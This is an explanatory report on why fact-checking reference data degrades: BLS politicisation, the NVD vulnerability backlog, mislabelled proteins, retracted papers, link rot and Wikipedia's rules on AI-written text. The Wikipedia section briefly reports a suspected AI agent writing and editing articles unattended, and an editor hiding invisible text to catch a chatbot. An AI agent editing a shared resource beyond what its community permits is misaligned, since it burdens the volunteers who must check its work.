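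A commissioner has more influence over how BLS presents and collects its data. Groshen added a three-month average of job growth to the monthly report, and Beach said a commissioner could try to make survey forms easier to fill in, though this would need White House involvement. Treasury & Risk (2025) gives both examples and reports that few of the rules protecting the agency's objectivity are in law. Bloomberg Tax's *BLS Data Changes Would Ripple to Labor Enforcement, Rules* suggests that a partisan commissioner could aim surveys at industries that are doing well. Changes of method are supposed to go through public consultation, so this would be slow and visible, but it would do more lasting damage than changing one month's figure.

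### The administration's case

The administration's argument that BLS had performed badly and that its head was responsible was stronger than its allegation of fraud. The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) lists large revisions and several security failures in 2024. A BLS economist had shared unpublished information with Wall Street firms, staff had put inflation data online half an hour early, and some firms had obtained the 818,000-job revision by telephone before it was published. The White House also argued that overstated job growth had encouraged the Federal Reserve to keep interest rates too high.

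The latest revisions were unusually large. CBS News' *How unusual are jobs numbers revisions?* cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that found the cut to the May and June figures was the largest two-month cut since 1968, excluding recessions. In September BLS announced a preliminary yearly correction of 911,000 jobs. The White House's *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right* (2025) called this the largest on record and proof that the agency was "broken".

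But large revisions are weak evidence of bad management. The cut of 258,000 lowered the estimated number of US jobs from 159.724 million to 159.466 million, or by 0.16 percent, according to figures in Axios' *Trump firing of BLS head imperils trust in economic data*. Christopher Waller, a governor of the Federal Reserve, had warned two weeks earlier that large downward revisions were likely, because other published data suggested them. Michigan Public (2025) explained that the 911,000 came from the routine yearly comparison with fuller records. The White House was relying on BLS's ability to correct itself when it cited that figure as proof that the economy had been weak under President Biden.

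The economics blog Econbrowser (2025) compared two-month revisions over several decades, adjusting for employment growth. It found that six earlier commissioners would also have lost their jobs by this standard, including Beach, whom Trump did not dismiss.

The leaks are harder to excuse, since preventing them is part of a commissioner's job. They might have justified an inquiry or even a dismissal. Trump instead accused McEntarfer of faking the numbers. A year later, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reported that no evidence of manipulation had emerged.

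### BLS after the dismissal

Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni of the conservative Heritage Foundation, a BLS critic who had suggested suspending the monthly jobs report. The White House withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. Deputy commissioner William Wiatrowski ran the agency until Brett Matsumoto took over on 11 August 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Brett Matsumoto, Commissioner*, 2026).

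Matsumoto had worked at BLS since 2015, and Groshen welcomed the choice. In *Opening Statement of Brett Matsumoto* (2026), he promised the Senate that career staff would approve any change to data or methods and that BLS would announce it in advance. Senator Angela Alsobrooks (2026), a Democrat, complained that he would not give her a direct answer about rising prices. The Senate confirmed him and dozens of other nominees in a single 51–47 vote.

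BLS has continued to publish bad news. On the day of Matsumoto's confirmation, it made its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. The staff's willingness to publish such figures is reassuring, but Matsumoto has no more legal protection than McEntarfer had. Mutikani reports that Groshen also fears the administration will include statisticians among the estimated 50,000 federal employees whose job protections it plans to remove.

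McEntarfer has compared her dismissal to events in Argentina, Greece and Turkey that she said led to higher inflation and borrowing costs, Rural Intelligence reported. The cases are only partly alike, because Argentina and Greece published false figures, whereas the US government punished a statistician and called apparently honest figures false.

That still makes checking harder. Someone who asks whether the economy added 73,000 jobs in July 2025 will find a BLS report supporting the figure and a White House page calling BLS incompetent. A fact-checking program that treats every government website as reputable has no simple way to choose between them. It would have to compare the evidence behind the two pages, and only BLS published a method and later estimates that anyone could use to test its figure. In NOTUS's *‘You Will Mislead People’*, Groshen says that sound data are also useless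 if nobody believes them.

### Putting a price on lost trust

In April 2026 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) published an attempt to measure what the dismissal had cost. Bloom, Groshen and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Reliable Statistics*, used an index that counts newspaper articles about uncertainty over economic policy. They calculated the cost in five steps:

1. The index averaged 251.2 in the week before the dismissal and 378.0 in the week that began with it, a rise of 126.8 points.
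2. To allow for the large job revisions, they estimated how such revisions had affected the index since 1985. This reduced the rise to 118.4 points.
3. Of 253 articles that mentioned "uncertainty" in the second week, 47 also mentioned McEntarfer or BLS. They therefore attributed 18.6 percent of the rise, or 22 points, to the dismissal.
4. Earlier research had linked a 90-point rise lasting a month to a fall of 1.1 percent in industrial production. In proportion, a 22-point rise lasting a week implies a fall of about 0.06 percent.
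5. Applied to a GDP of $31.1 trillion, this comes to $19.3 billion.

BLS had a budget of $704 million that year, so they concluded that trust in its figures is worth about $25 for every $1 of budget.

The effect of the dismissal is difficult to isolate in the second week, which began with news of higher tariffs and ended with their introduction. Late on 31 July, Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Further Modifying the Reciprocal Tariff Rates* (2025), that raised import taxes on goods from most US trading partners. News From The States blamed that order and the weak jobs data for the next day's fall in share prices. The new tariffs took effect on 7 August, according to Global Trade Alert's *United States of America*. A governor of the Federal Reserve also announced her resignation on 1 August.

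Bloom and colleagues tried to remove the effect of other news by counting only articles that mentioned McEntarfer or BLS. But almost any article about the jobs report mentions BLS. If a reporter wrote that tariffs and weak hiring had increased uncertainty, and cited BLS for the hiring figures, the article would be counted even if it didn't mention the dismissal. The adjustment for revisions doesn't solve this, because it covers only their size, not their direction, and leaves out July's weak hiring.

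The method could also understate the effect. The rise accounts for only about a third of the index in the second week. The 47 articles could explain more than half of the rise, instead of 18.6 percent, if none of them would have appeared without the dismissal, but they explain none of it if all of them would have appeared anyway. The study's upper estimate is $73 billion, which assumes that the dismissal and the resignation at the Federal Reserve caused all of the adjusted rise.

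The last two steps are also doubtful. The study applies a fall in industrial production to the whole economy, although industry usually fluctuates more than services do. The $25 figure comes from comparing the cost of losing some trust with the cost of running the entire agency, so it doesn't mean that another dollar for BLS would produce $25 of benefit. Bloom and colleagues call the estimate back-of-the-envelope but consider it conservative, because the public lost only part of its trust and BLS data have many other uses. Groshen, one of the researchers, is a former BLS commissioner, and McEntarfer commented on a draft.

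The dismissal very probably increased uncertainty, because it was front-page news for days and gave investors a new reason to doubt official data. The $20 billion figure is best read as an illustration of how large the cost could be.

### US data removed or ended since 2025

US agencies have also removed data or stopped collecting them. The documented reasons vary, though critics often suspect that the administration wanted to hide something.

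| Data | What happened | Documented reason | Motive that critics infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), including a survey of high-school students | The CDC took them offline in January 2025 | Orders to remove material on "gender ideology" | The orders themselves state the motive |
| Database of weather disasters costing at least $1 billion | The government's weather and ocean agency stopped updating it in May 2025 | Changed priorities and staffing | Hiding the cost of climate change |
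| Yearly survey of how many households struggle to afford food | The Department of Agriculture ended it in September 2025 | The department called it "redundant, costly, politicized" | Hiding the effects of cuts to food aid |
| About 350 producer price indices and part of the consumer price sample | BLS ended or suspended them in 2025 | Shortage of staff and money | Little evidence of a political motive |

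The suspicion about the food survey is reasonable, because the department ended it only two months after Congress cut food aid, but timing alone can't prove the motive. Whatever the reason, it will be much harder to test a claim that the cuts increased hunger without a replacement survey.

In February 2025 a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore many of the missing pages. Some returned with a notice that the administration rejected their content. A checker can therefore find correct data on the same official page as a notice rejecting it.

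Other changes were less obvious. Janet Freilich and Aaron Kesselheim compared current and archived versions of 232 federal health datasets for *The Lancet* in 2025 and found substantial changes in 114. Most replaced the word "gender" with "sex", and the agencies had recorded few of the changes. The numbers stayed the same, so comparing them would not reveal the change, but the new label is wrong if the survey asked people about their gender.

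The largest loss outside the United States was to the Demographic and Health Surveys, which the US Agency for International Development had funded since 1984. Interviewers had carried out more than 400 surveys in about 90 countries, asking women about births, child deaths, nutrition and health care. Many of these countries don't register every death, so the surveys are among their main sources of data on child mortality.

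The administration cancelled the programme's contract in February 2025. The documented reason is that it was ending most foreign aid after a review of whether each programme served US interests. There is no good evidence that it singled out the surveys to hide their results. The Gates Foundation later provided temporary funding so that some unfinished surveys could continue.

The same decision cut both health programmes and the surveys that could show what happened to children afterwards, though this overlap may not have been planned. A country without a new survey will still have a child mortality rate in international databases, but statisticians will have to estimate it partly by extending earlier trends. If a checker compares a chatbot's claim that deaths rose after the cuts with such an estimate, the result will depend largely on what the statisticians assumed.

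## How scientific and technical databases fall behind or disappear

A database can become unreliable without anyone tampering with it. Its maintainers must do five kinds of routine work, and a checker sees a different problem depending on which one fails.

| Work | What the keepers do | What a checker finds when it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Collect new records and give each an identifier | No record of something recent |
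| Checking | Confirm each record and fill in missing details | An incomplete record |
| Correction | Fix errors, including copies of them | A wrong answer that several records support |
| Withdrawal | Mark records that nobody should rely on any more | A discredited record that looks sound |
| Hosting | Keep the records online at a stable address | A dead link |

### The backlog in the US vulnerability database

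When someone reports a software flaw that could let an attacker in, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives it a number, such as CVE-2017-0144, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Its analysts then do the checking, which they call *enrichment*. They score the flaw's severity, classify its cause, add references and list the affected products in a standard format that software can read.

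Suppose a hospital asks a chatbot whether version 4.2 of its records program has any known flaws, and the chatbot says no. A checker can search the NVD for that program and version. But if analysts haven't yet listed the products a recent flaw affects, the search may miss it and appear to confirm the chatbot's answer.

Enrichment almost stopped in February 2024, when the contract for the analysts lapsed. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explains how this happened. The contract was reserved for small businesses, and a larger company had bought the contractor in 2021. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a new contract, but did not sign one until May 2024. Meanwhile, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had provided nearly $3.8 million in 2023, about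 half of the NVD's funding, but did not renew its support. The official overseeing the database was unwilling to ask for more money, and NIST's leaders transferred some only after enrichment had nearly stopped for over a month.

NIST then promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. It had about 13,000 flaws waiting at the start of June, so it needed to process roughly 6,200 a month, including new arrivals. It has never processed more than 5,000 in a month. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

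On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every security flaw (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have used and to those in software that the federal government uses or in certain critical software. It moved all flaws from before March 2026 that were still waiting for analysis into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular flaw.

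The size of the backlog therefore depends partly on how NIST labels records. In *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger’s Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026), a critic with long experience of a rival database, counted 123,755 flaws labelled "Not Scheduled" on 15 April and only 46,788 on 7 May, and asked where the other 77,000 had gone. Most had probably changed category, because NIST had said it would relabel a large group of older records in batches, and the count fell in four steps of 18,000 to 20,000. That would still leave about 47,000 flaws with no date for enrichment.

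The number of new flaws has also grown much faster than forecast. In April, forecasts for 2026 ranged from about 50,000 to 70,135 (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*). By 18 November the total had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). AI tools that find flaws are a major cause. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, far more than in any earlier year, but the same number would cover at most two fifths of this year's flaws. In August it asked the public for ideas on automating the work, due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

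NIST accepted all the inspector general's recommendations but called the report unfair. It argued that the report ignored both the surge in flaws that came with AI and NIST's legal duties, such as scoring flaws in open-source software. The surge is a good explanation of why NIST cannot catch up now, but not of the original stoppage, which came 19 months after managers learned that they needed a new contractor.

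One of their disagreements is about *provenance*, the record of where data came from. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, and NIST could have used the results to reduce its backlog. But until March 2025 the NVD's software could not show who had supplied each detail, so CISA's work would have appeared under NIST's name, and NIST refused to publish it that way. The inspector general considered the delay unjustified because both agencies work from the same public information. NIST's refusal was reasonable in principle, because a checker needs to know whether two agencies reached the same answer separately or one copied the other. But with thousands of flaws waiting, NIST should have changed the software much sooner.

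Even a complete record involves considerable judgement. The inspector general had two specialists separately score each of 69 flaws, and their full assessments matched for only 8. The test was strict because each assessment has eight parts and a single difference counted as a mismatch. If the parts are independent, about 77 percent agreement on each would produce this result (0.77⁸ ≈ 0.12). NIST's own analysts also train for months and double-check their scores. Still, a benchmark that treats one published severity score as the only correct answer would probably penalise some defensible answers.

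### One funder for every flaw number

The NVD and many other databases, including the European Union's, depend on the CVE programme for their incoming records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* describes the EU database as built on CVE numbers. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, and it pays MITRE, a non-profit, to run the programme.

On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run CVE, a database of cyber vulnerabilities, would expire the next day. Krebs on Security's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reported that existing records would stay online but MITRE would add no new ones. CISA extended the contract by 11 months that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025).

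The CVE Program, the world's main numbering system for software flaws, came within a day of stopping because one contract was about to run out. CISA said there had been "no funding issue" but a problem of contract administration, whereas Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* reported a MITRE vice-president as saying that CISA had "identified incremental funding".

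In January 2026 the board heard that the programme's funding would continue well beyond the extension. The institute wants other governments to share the cost and control. CISA argues that it should keep leading the programme because private owners would have conflicts of interest and put shareholders ahead of national security. That is a good argument against privatisation but a weaker one against joint government funding, which would not put shareholders in charge.

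Funding doesn't guarantee accurate records either. MITRE has acknowledged that 87 percent of its own recent CVE records carry an inaccurate publication time (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). An old system causes the errors, and MITRE plans to retire it in 2027. A chatbot that correctly says which of two flaws became public first could fail a check against those records. In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the CVE programme's data. It lists possible measures, such as how often records need correcting, but sets no targets for them (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

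### Wrong protein labels that spread by copying

Anyone who opens the record can see that a product list is missing, but a wrong label is harder to notice, especially when other records contain the same mistake.

Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the chain of amino acids it is made of, much faster than they can test what the protein does. Databases therefore label most new proteins using a program that finds a protein with a similar sequence and copies its label.

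Suppose laboratory tests show that protein A breaks down a certain sugar. Protein B gets the same label because it resembles A, then C gets it because it resembles B, and so on through protein F. C may be much less like A than B is. If each protein has a 90 percent chance of being labeled correctly when the label it copies was correct, and a wrong label never becomes right by chance, F's label has only a 59 percent chance of being right (0.9⁵). Someone who looks up F's function will find six records that agree, although only A's comes from an experiment.

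*Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), by Alexandra Schnoes, Patricia Babbitt and colleagues, measured how often databases mislabel the functions of enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The researchers examined 37 enzyme families whose functions were well known from experiments. In three large databases that relied mostly on automatic labels, average error rates ranged from 5 to 63 percent across the six groups containing these families. The most common mistake was a label more specific than the evidence supported. The rates are probably higher than for proteins in general, because the researchers chose groups in which similar enzymes do different jobs.

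In 2021 Elzbieta Rembeza and Martin Engqvist selected 122 proteins from one class of enzyme, as a representative sample, for laboratory testing. They concluded from the results that at least 78 percent of the proteins in that class had the wrong label. A single class is weak evidence of the average error rate across classes, but the result shows how far an error can spread before anyone checks it by experiment.

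Schnoes and colleagues found almost no errors for most families in a fourth database, Swiss-Prot, whose curators read the research on each protein and review its label by hand. This work is slow, so Swiss-Prot has only a little over half a million entries, while its automatically labelled companion, TrEMBL, has more than 100 million. Curators also attach evidence codes to many labels that let users distinguish experimental results from copied ones, but a checker who ignores the codes loses most of the benefit.

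Curators sometimes can't fix the errors they find. In GenBank, the main US archive of gene sequences, generally only the original submitter can change a record, because the archive is meant to preserve what scientists submitted. GenBank's staff also publish a separate curated collection, RefSeq, but a correction there doesn't change the original record or the labels that other databases copied from it.

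AI predictions can have the same problem. In 2023 researchers published a deep-learning model's predictions for 450 proteins of unknown function in the bacterium *E. coli*. Valérie de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues (2025) checked them and found that many were probably wrong. For example, the model gave the protein YciO the same function as TsaC. But earlier experiments had shown that the bacterium needs TsaC even when it has YciO, so YciO evidently can't replace it. De Crécy-Lagard had studied these proteins for years, but a checker who only compared the prediction with the labels of similar proteins could easily have accepted it.

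### Retracted papers that remain in use

When a journal finds that a paper is seriously flawed or fraudulent, it can publish a retraction notice. The notice doesn't change copies that readers have already downloaded or language models already trained on the text. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited an article after its retraction, and found that only 5.4 percent acknowledged the retraction.

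In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 widely discussed articles, 30 times each. All the articles had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. None of the 6,510 assessments mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received fairly high scores.

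GPT-4o-mini was a small model without a search tool, and the question was about quality, which a human reviewer might also judge without checking for a retraction. The model's result on the researchers' second test is harder to excuse. They asked it 10 times whether each of 61 claims from the retracted articles was true, and about two thirds of the answers were positive.

A search tool helps only if it checks retraction records. In September 2025 *MIT Technology Review* reported on a test in which it asked four AI research tools, all able to look up papers, about the subjects of 21 retracted papers. Elicit cited 5 of the retracted papers, Perplexity 11, Ai2 ScholarQA 17 and Consensus 18, and none of the tools mentioned the retractions. Consensus then added several sources of retraction data and cited only 5 in a repeat of the test. The sample is small and the tools are more than a year old,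 so current models may do considerably better. But Consensus's improvement suggests that what it had lacked was retraction data, which a more capable model would still need.

Much of that data comes from Retraction Watch, whose staff compile retractions by hand because publishers often announce them inconsistently. In 2023 Crossref, a non-profit organisation that registers identifiers for scholarly articles, bought the database and made it free to use, so any AI company can use it to screen its sources. Crossref agreed to pay only $175,000 at first, then $120,000 a year, rising by 5 percent annually.

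A retraction doesn't prove that everything in the paper is false. A journal may retract an article for plagiarism even if its results are correct. A fact-checker should usually treat a claim that rests only on a retracted paper as unsupported and look for another source. A fact-checker that already distinguishes "unsupported" from "false" could do this easily if its data included the retraction.

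### Pages and databases that disappear

Checking a claim also becomes harder when its source goes offline, a problem known as link rot. For *When Online Content Disappears* (2024), the Pew Research Center sampled nearly a million pages that Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, had saved between 2013 and 2023. A quarter of the pages no longer worked in October 2023. Among those from 2013, the share was 38 percent.

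Many pages seem to vanish soon after they appear, since 8 percent of the pages collected in 2023 had already disappeared by October. A steady loss of under 5 percent a year would be enough to produce that 38 percent over ten years. These figures also understate the loss for someone checking a claim, because Pew counted a page as gone only if the server was missing or returned an error. A page that still loaded but no longer contained the original information counted as available.

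Pew also found at least one broken link on 21 percent of government pages and 23 percent of news pages, and at least one dead reference link in 54 percent of Wikipedia articles. These percentages make the problem look worse than it is, because an article with 50 references counts even if only one link is dead. About 11 percent of all the Wikipedia references were dead. A copy in a web archive can often replace a dead page.

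Archives are less likely to save a whole database than an ordinary web page, because the programs that copy pages often can't reach records that appear only in response to a search. *Disappearing Repositories* (2023), by Dorothea Strecker and colleagues, covers 191 research data repositories that had closed. These made up 6.2 percent of the repositories in a large international registry, but the real share is probably higher because the figure includes only closures that the registry had recorded. The median age at closure was 12 years. Only 44 percent of the closed repositories had moved their data to another repository, and another 12 percent still offered limited access.

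### Why the Protein Data Bank has lasted

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) has lasted longer than most scientific databases. It opened in 1971 with seven structures, each giving the positions of the atoms in a protein, and now has more than 240,000. Anyone can use it for free.

Journals enforce the PDB's most important rule. Since the 1990s, the leading journals have refused to publish a new protein structure unless its discoverers deposit it in the archive, so scientists who want the credit have to supply the data. They also have to use the archive's standard format, which saves its staff much of the work that NVD analysts do when they rewrite software companies' product lists.

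Since 2008, anyone depositing a structure determined with X-rays has had to submit the underlying measurements as well as the structure. Software tests whether the atoms are in physically plausible positions and fit the measurements, and curators review the entry. The resulting report is available to journ 'referees before publication and to everyone afterwards. If a structure later proves wrong, the archive marks it as obsolete, keeps the old file and points to any replacement, so someone who follows an old reference will find the warning with the data.

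The archive's funding is spread more widely than the CVE programme's. Partners in the United States, Europe and Japan have run it together since 2003, and each raises its own money. The US partner receives grants from the National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy. The European partner is supported by the governments that fund the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and by the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. The partners divide new deposits by region and all distribute the same data, so losing one would cause delays but not erase the archive. The US share still depends on grants that need regular renewal, and that money would be difficult to replace.

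Other databases can't simply copy these rules. The PDB receives fewer than 20,000 structures a year, mostly from scientists who need an entry to publish. The CVE programme recorded more than 100,000 flaws in less than 11 months of 2026, and refusing incomplete reports could leave dangerous flaws without a CVE number. The programme could more safely ask large software companies for complete lists of affected products, since they know which of their versions have each flaw.

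The PDB's rules also work better for finding errors than for removing them. In 2006 *Nature* published a structure of C3b, a protein of the immune system, from a laboratory in Alabama. The laboratory had deposited its measurements, and within a year other crystallographers showed that they lacked features any real crystal would produce. The university concluded in 2009 that the structure was probably fabricated. *Nature* did not retract the paper until 2016.

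## Wikipedia as a source of reference answers

Benchmarks such as Google's FACTS suite take many of their reference answers from Wikipedia. Its volunteer editors ask whether a reliable publication supports each statement, because they have no measurements of their own. The Protein Data Bank's curators, by contrast, can test a new structure against the measurements behind it.

### How editors keep an article accurate

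Anyone can change almost any Wikipedia article, and the change appears at once. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, if an editor challenges a claim, the person who added it must cite a reliable, published source that directly supports it. Without such a source, anyone may remove the claim. The policy favours publishers with a reputation for checking facts, such as academic journals and established newspapers, and rejects most self-published material.

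Suppose someone changes the growth rate in the article on Norland from 0.4 to 4 percent.

1. The software saves the new version in the page's history with the time and the editor's account name, and keeps every earlier version.
2. A bot may recognise the change as vandalism and undo it within seconds. If it doesn't, volunteers who patrol recent changes may notice, as may anyone who has put the article on a personal watchlist.
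3. Any of them can revert the change, which restores the earlier text.
4. If the first editor puts 4 percent back, the two should discuss it on the article's talk page. Anyone who reverts the same page more than three times in 24 hours risks a block.
5. If they still disagree, they can ask other editors to comment. Administrators can lock the page in the meantime. An elected committee of arbitrators takes the worst disputes, but it rules on how editors behaved and leaves the content to them.

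Bots remove a large share of the damaging edits on Wikipedia. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (Song, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found damaging edits lasted far longer when the anti-vandalism bots were offline.

Patrolling works best on errors that look implausible. If a country's economy usually grows by half a percent a quarter, a growth rate of 4 percent would stand out, but a change from 0.4 to 0.6 percent would not, particularly if the edit linked to the statistical office's first estimate.

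### What a citation certifies

Wikipedia's verifiability policy used to include the summary "verifiability, not truth". A proper citation shows that a reliable publisher has made the claim, but the publisher may be wrong. If every newspaper misprinted Norland's growth rate, a statistician who had calculated the real one could not use it to correct the article until somebody published it.

Most editors are anonymous, which helps explain this seemingly perverse rule. Editors can open a link and read the source, but they can't tell whether an account belongs to a statistician. Some editors still think the rule is too weak. *Verifiability, and truth*, a Wikipedia essay without the force of policy, argues that content must also match the known facts.

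Published sources are usually right, and so is Wikipedia. In 2005 the journal *Nature* asked experts to compare 42 Wikipedia science articles with their counterparts in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. They found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, an average of about four per article in Wikipedia and three in *Britannica*. *Britannica* disputed the method, and the comparison is old and covered only science.

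### How a false claim becomes its own source

A citation is much weaker evidence for a claim if the publisher got the claim from Wikipedia. This can happen when somebody adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it without attribution, and an editor then cites the newspaper as evidence for it. Wikipedia's policy forbids citing Wikipedia or publications that rely on it, but an editor can rarely tell from a newspaper article that the journalist relied on Wikipedia.

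The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* documents a Wikipedia hoax that lasted ten years. In February 2012 a lecturer warned a class of British students not to trust Wikipedia, and mentioned a friend who had named himself there as the inventor of the toaster. A student called Alex replaced the friend's name with that of Alan MacMasters, who was sitting next to him. The *Daily Mirror* soon listed MacMasters' toaster among great British inventions. A year later Alex wrote a whole article about MacMasters and illustrated it with a doctored photograph of himself. He kept adding to the article, and cited press reports that repeated his false claims, which he said would then "become fact".

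More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the inventor, and a Scottish government website listed the electric toaster as an example of the nation's inventiveness. Under the policy, a surprising claim needs several good sources, but by then several such sources supported the hoax. The hoax ended in 2022, when a 15-year-old boy thought the photograph looked edited and said so on Reddit. Wikipedia's editors nominated the article for deletion within a day.

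A checker who counted sources would have become more confident in the MacMasters claim each year. The page history allows a better test because it shows when the claim was first added. If nobody can find a source older than that edit, the later sources may all derive from it. Checking the history takes more work than reading the current article, and an automatic fact-checker that retrieves only the current text cannot do it.

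### The rules on AI text

Language models made it much easier to write a plausible article with plausible citations. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, describes running the 3,078 new articles its programmes had produced since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Pangram flagged 178, none from before the launch of ChatGPT, and about half of Wiki Education's staff spent a month checking the flagged articles by hand.

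They expected invented sources, but found them in only 7 percent of the flagged articles. More than two thirds cited real, relevant publications that did not contain the information attributed to them, a fault that checking only whether the sources existed would miss. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

Wikipedia's editors tightened the rules in three steps:

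- In August 2025 they let administrators delete an obviously machine-written, unreviewed article at once, without the usual seven-day discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that bogus text which takes moments to generate must be just as quick to delete.
- On 24 November 2025 they adopted a short guideline, which Willison (2025) reproduces, against using language models to write new articles from scratch.
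- On 20 March 2026 they extended it to prohibit generating or rewriting article content with a language model. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

The March guideline has two exceptions. Editors may use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate an article from another language, but heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that they must know that language well enough to confirm the translation and must check the original's sources. The German-language edition had adopted its own ban in February, with almost two thirds in favour.

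AI agents, which can edit without a person at the keyboard, added to the pressure. In early March a suspected agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the new guideline, told Adair (2026) that an agent could "run wild 24 hours per day" and do far more damage than a human editor. Adair's article, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, also quotes David Lovett, a veteran editor who thinks the rule is still too lenient.

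### The case against the ban

The best argument against the ban is that readers need a sentence to be accurate and supported by its source, whoever or whatever wrote it. The verifiability policy already lets editors remove text that does not meet this standard. Wiki Education's evidence also comes from chatbots of 2025 and earlier, and the organisation warns that its findings may not hold for later ones.

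Supporters of a ban can answer that reading every source takes far longer than generating the text. Wiki Education's staff spent much more time cleaning up the flagged articles than the editors had probably spent creating them. A ban on generated text spares volunteers this work only if they can recognise such text.

Recognising AI-written text is difficult. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing cites a 2025 preprint in which experienced judges recognised 90 percent of AI-written texts and mistook 3.3 percent of human ones for AI. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 new articles are AI-written. Such judges would flag 45 of them and wrongly flag about 31 of the 950 that people wrote, so about two in five of their accusations would be false. In another study cited on the page, readers recognised only 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones. At those rates, more than nine in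 ten accusations would be false.

The guideline allows for this. Information Age reports that editors need more evidence than style to justify sanctions. But an accusation can do harm even without a sanction. In an online discussion, *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, an editor of 16 years describes being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article and getting no redress from Wikipedia's arbitrators or the foundation that runs the site. The editor also describes a dispute in which an author had to deny four times that they had used AI, and an enforcing editor put invisible text in a message to try to catch a chatbot writing the replies. This is one side's account, and nobody has confirmed it.

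Software probably detects AI text better than most readers do. Researchers ran the detector Pangram on student edits from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, and it classed all of them as human. In late 2025, Wiki Education ran it on participants' work in near real time and emailed those it flagged. Only 5 percent of participants added AI text to live articles, compared with the roughly 25 percent projected from the earlier trend. However, Wiki Education also used Pangram to measure the outcome, so anyone who learned to disguise AI text would count as a success.

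The ban is a reasonable way to limit how much unchecked text people submit. When editors decide what to do about a particular article or person, a failed check of the sources is much better evidence than a suspicious style, and nobody has to prove how the text was produced.

### A language model on Korean Wikipedia

Korean Wikipedia relies heavily on translation. It has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only 2.5 percent as many active contributors, according to an editor whom Song and colleagues interviewed. In spring 2025 a Korean editor, with money from the charity Wikimedia Korea, released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles together with their links, citations and templates. WikiVault can also draft new articles, but editors seldom used it for that because the drafts tended to cite blogs and other unsuitable sources.

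Only 55 people used WikiVault in its first ten months. They created 7,607 articles with it, 11 percent of all new articles, and added 27 percent of all new text. Nearly 80 percent of the users had made more than 1,000 edits before they tried it.

The developers had anticipated some of the risks. Editors had to switch the tool on in their settings and saw a notice that they were responsible for reviewing the translation, and the software tagged every edit so that others could find it. Even so, reviewers fell behind. Some editors compared each translation closely with the original, while one usually published at once and planned to review later. Another editor counted 3,366 translations waiting for review. The community set up a team to work through WikiVault's share, and on 23 February 2026 it limited each person's daily use of the tool. The study's data end on that date, so they can't show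 whether the limit worked.

This is good evidence that volunteers can adopt a language model, monitor it and restrict it without banning it. But they consented late, because the developers kept quiet about the project until people could try it. The developers expected an announcement to start an exhausting argument about AI. All ten interviewees had used WikiVault, and one later co-wrote the study, so it includes little from people who disliked the tool.

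Song and colleagues also did not measure whether the articles were accurate. New WikiVault articles were about 14 percentage points more likely than similar articles to have text removed in the week they were created, but they had no lasting increase in editing. Mistakes that were not corrected in the first week may therefore remain.

Translation also copies errors from one edition to another. One interviewee said that using WikiVault means assuming the English article's sources are sound, since many are hard to get in Korea. The English guideline would require a translator to check those sources. If the toaster hoax were still online, WikiVault could translate it into Korean with all its citations, and a checker might mistake the two editions for independent sources.

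### Readers, editors and money

Wikipedia depends on people to do this checking, and many of them start as readers. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs the site, announced that human page views had fallen by about 8 percent compared with the same months of 2024. It blamed search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly, often from Wikipedia's text, and the popularity of social video among young people. It feared that fewer visits would mean fewer volunteers and donors.

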